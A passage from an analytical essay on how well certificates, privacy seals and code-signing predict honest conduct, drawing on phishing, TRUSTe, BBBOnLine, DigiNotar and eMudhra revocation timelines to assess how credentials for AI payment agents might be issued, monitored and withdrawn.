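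CFOtech UK reports a newer figure from the security company Zscaler, which found that 95% of phishing travelled in encrypted traffic from October 2025 to March 2026. This isn't a count of sites with valid certificates, and Zscaler has a commercial interest in persuading companies to inspect encrypted traffic. As recently as August 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Suspected Phishing Sites Use Valid TLS Certificates to Mimic WhatsApp and Instagram* (2026) described suspected phishing sites with day-old certificates from authorities including Let's Encrypt and Google Trust Services.

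These authorities had done their job, which is to check that an applicant controls a domain. *Security Analysis on Practices of Certificate Authorities in the HTTPS Phishing Ecosystem* (2021) notes that users often take the browser's security indicators to mean that a site is legitimate.

By Edelman's condition, a valid certificate is now only weak evidence that a site is honest. If 99% of honest sites and 95% of phishing sites have one, a valid certificate raises the odds that a site is honest by only 4%. A missing certificate is much more informative, because phishing sites are five times as likely to lack one. If most honest operators come to sign their agent cards, callers will likewise learn more from a missing signature than from a valid one.

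Unlike a person, a payment agent can avoid look-alike domains by comparing each address exactly with the one its company has on record. That doesn't help if criminals take over the real site, because the site still has a valid certificate with the correct name. Digital Transactions reports that many phishers hijack existing domains.

### Checks that applicants can fail

None of these systems offers clear proof that a certificate predicted good conduct, though BBBOnLine's privacy seal comes closest. Applicants had to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and pass a detailed review. TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' descriptions of themselves. The two seals had similar maximum fees, at $7,000 and $7,999 a year, so price doesn't explain the difference between them. Zhao and colleagues found no significant link between the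 price of a code-signing certificate and the amount of abuse, although they compared only ten authorities.

The evidence for BBBOnLine's stricter privacy seal is weak. Only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, but its advantage over other sites was not statistically significant. Among sites with downloads or forms, its members did slightly worse than others, though that difference wasn't significant either. The review was also slow. BBBOnLine's website reported only 631 seals issued when Edelman was writing, and the programme closed to new applicants after he had finished a draft.

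Checks on applicants also have to catch people who reapply under a new identity. Zhao and colleagues describe an attacker who lost two certificates from the certificate authority Sectigo, then got 16 more from it under fake identities. An issuer of agent credentials could face this problem far more often, because one operator can create thousands of agents.

### Liability

TRUSTe had little to lose by approving a bad site. Its terms forbade visitors to rely on its certifications, and it earned a fee only when it approved a site. Edelman proposes making such companies liable when they fall short of a reasonable standard of care, but nobody has tested whether this would improve their decisions.

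A certification authority that loses control of its keys can go out of business. The Dutch government and most browser makers withdrew their trust in DigiNotar within days of the public disclosure of its breach, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September 2011. This risk gives authorities a strong reason to guard their keys, but not to care what their customers do with valid certificates. An auditor of AI agents could promise compensation if its test result proves false. The contract would have to define "false" precisely, since an agent that passes a fair test can still make a mistake later.

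### Monitoring and withdrawal

TRUSTe mainly waited for complaints. It received 3,416 between January 2003 and Edelman's study, and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had reportedly revoked two certifications in ten years. SiteAdvisor found the bad sites by using them as a customer would. An issuer could monitor agents similarly by placing small orders through ordinary accounts, so they couldn't easily tell a test from a sale.

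The issuer must then be able to withdraw its approval everywhere. In October 2026 a researcher showed that he had the private keys of eight intermediate authorities run by the Indian company eMudhra. *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates* (Kumar, 2026) reports that six were for websites and two for signing software. *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the company blamed a script that generated weak keys, found no evidence of misuse, and left the global web certificate business.

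*eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) gives the dates on which the main browsers and systems blocked the certificates, and Oakley (2026), in *Compromised eMudhra certificates, an update*, adds those for command-line tools on Apple's computers:

| Software | When it blocked the certificates |
|---|---|
| Firefox and Chrome | 17 October, the day of the report |
| Apple devices | 19 October |
| Microsoft | 20 October |
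| `curl` and similar tools on recent versions of macOS | 9 November |
| The same tools on macOS 10.15 to 14 | 20 November |
| The same tools on older versions | Only if the user removes the certificates by hand |

Many agents connect through tools and libraries like those in the last three rows. On a Mac, a payment agent that used `curl` could have accepted a forged certificate for Northfield's domain for more than three weeks after Chrome began rejecting it.
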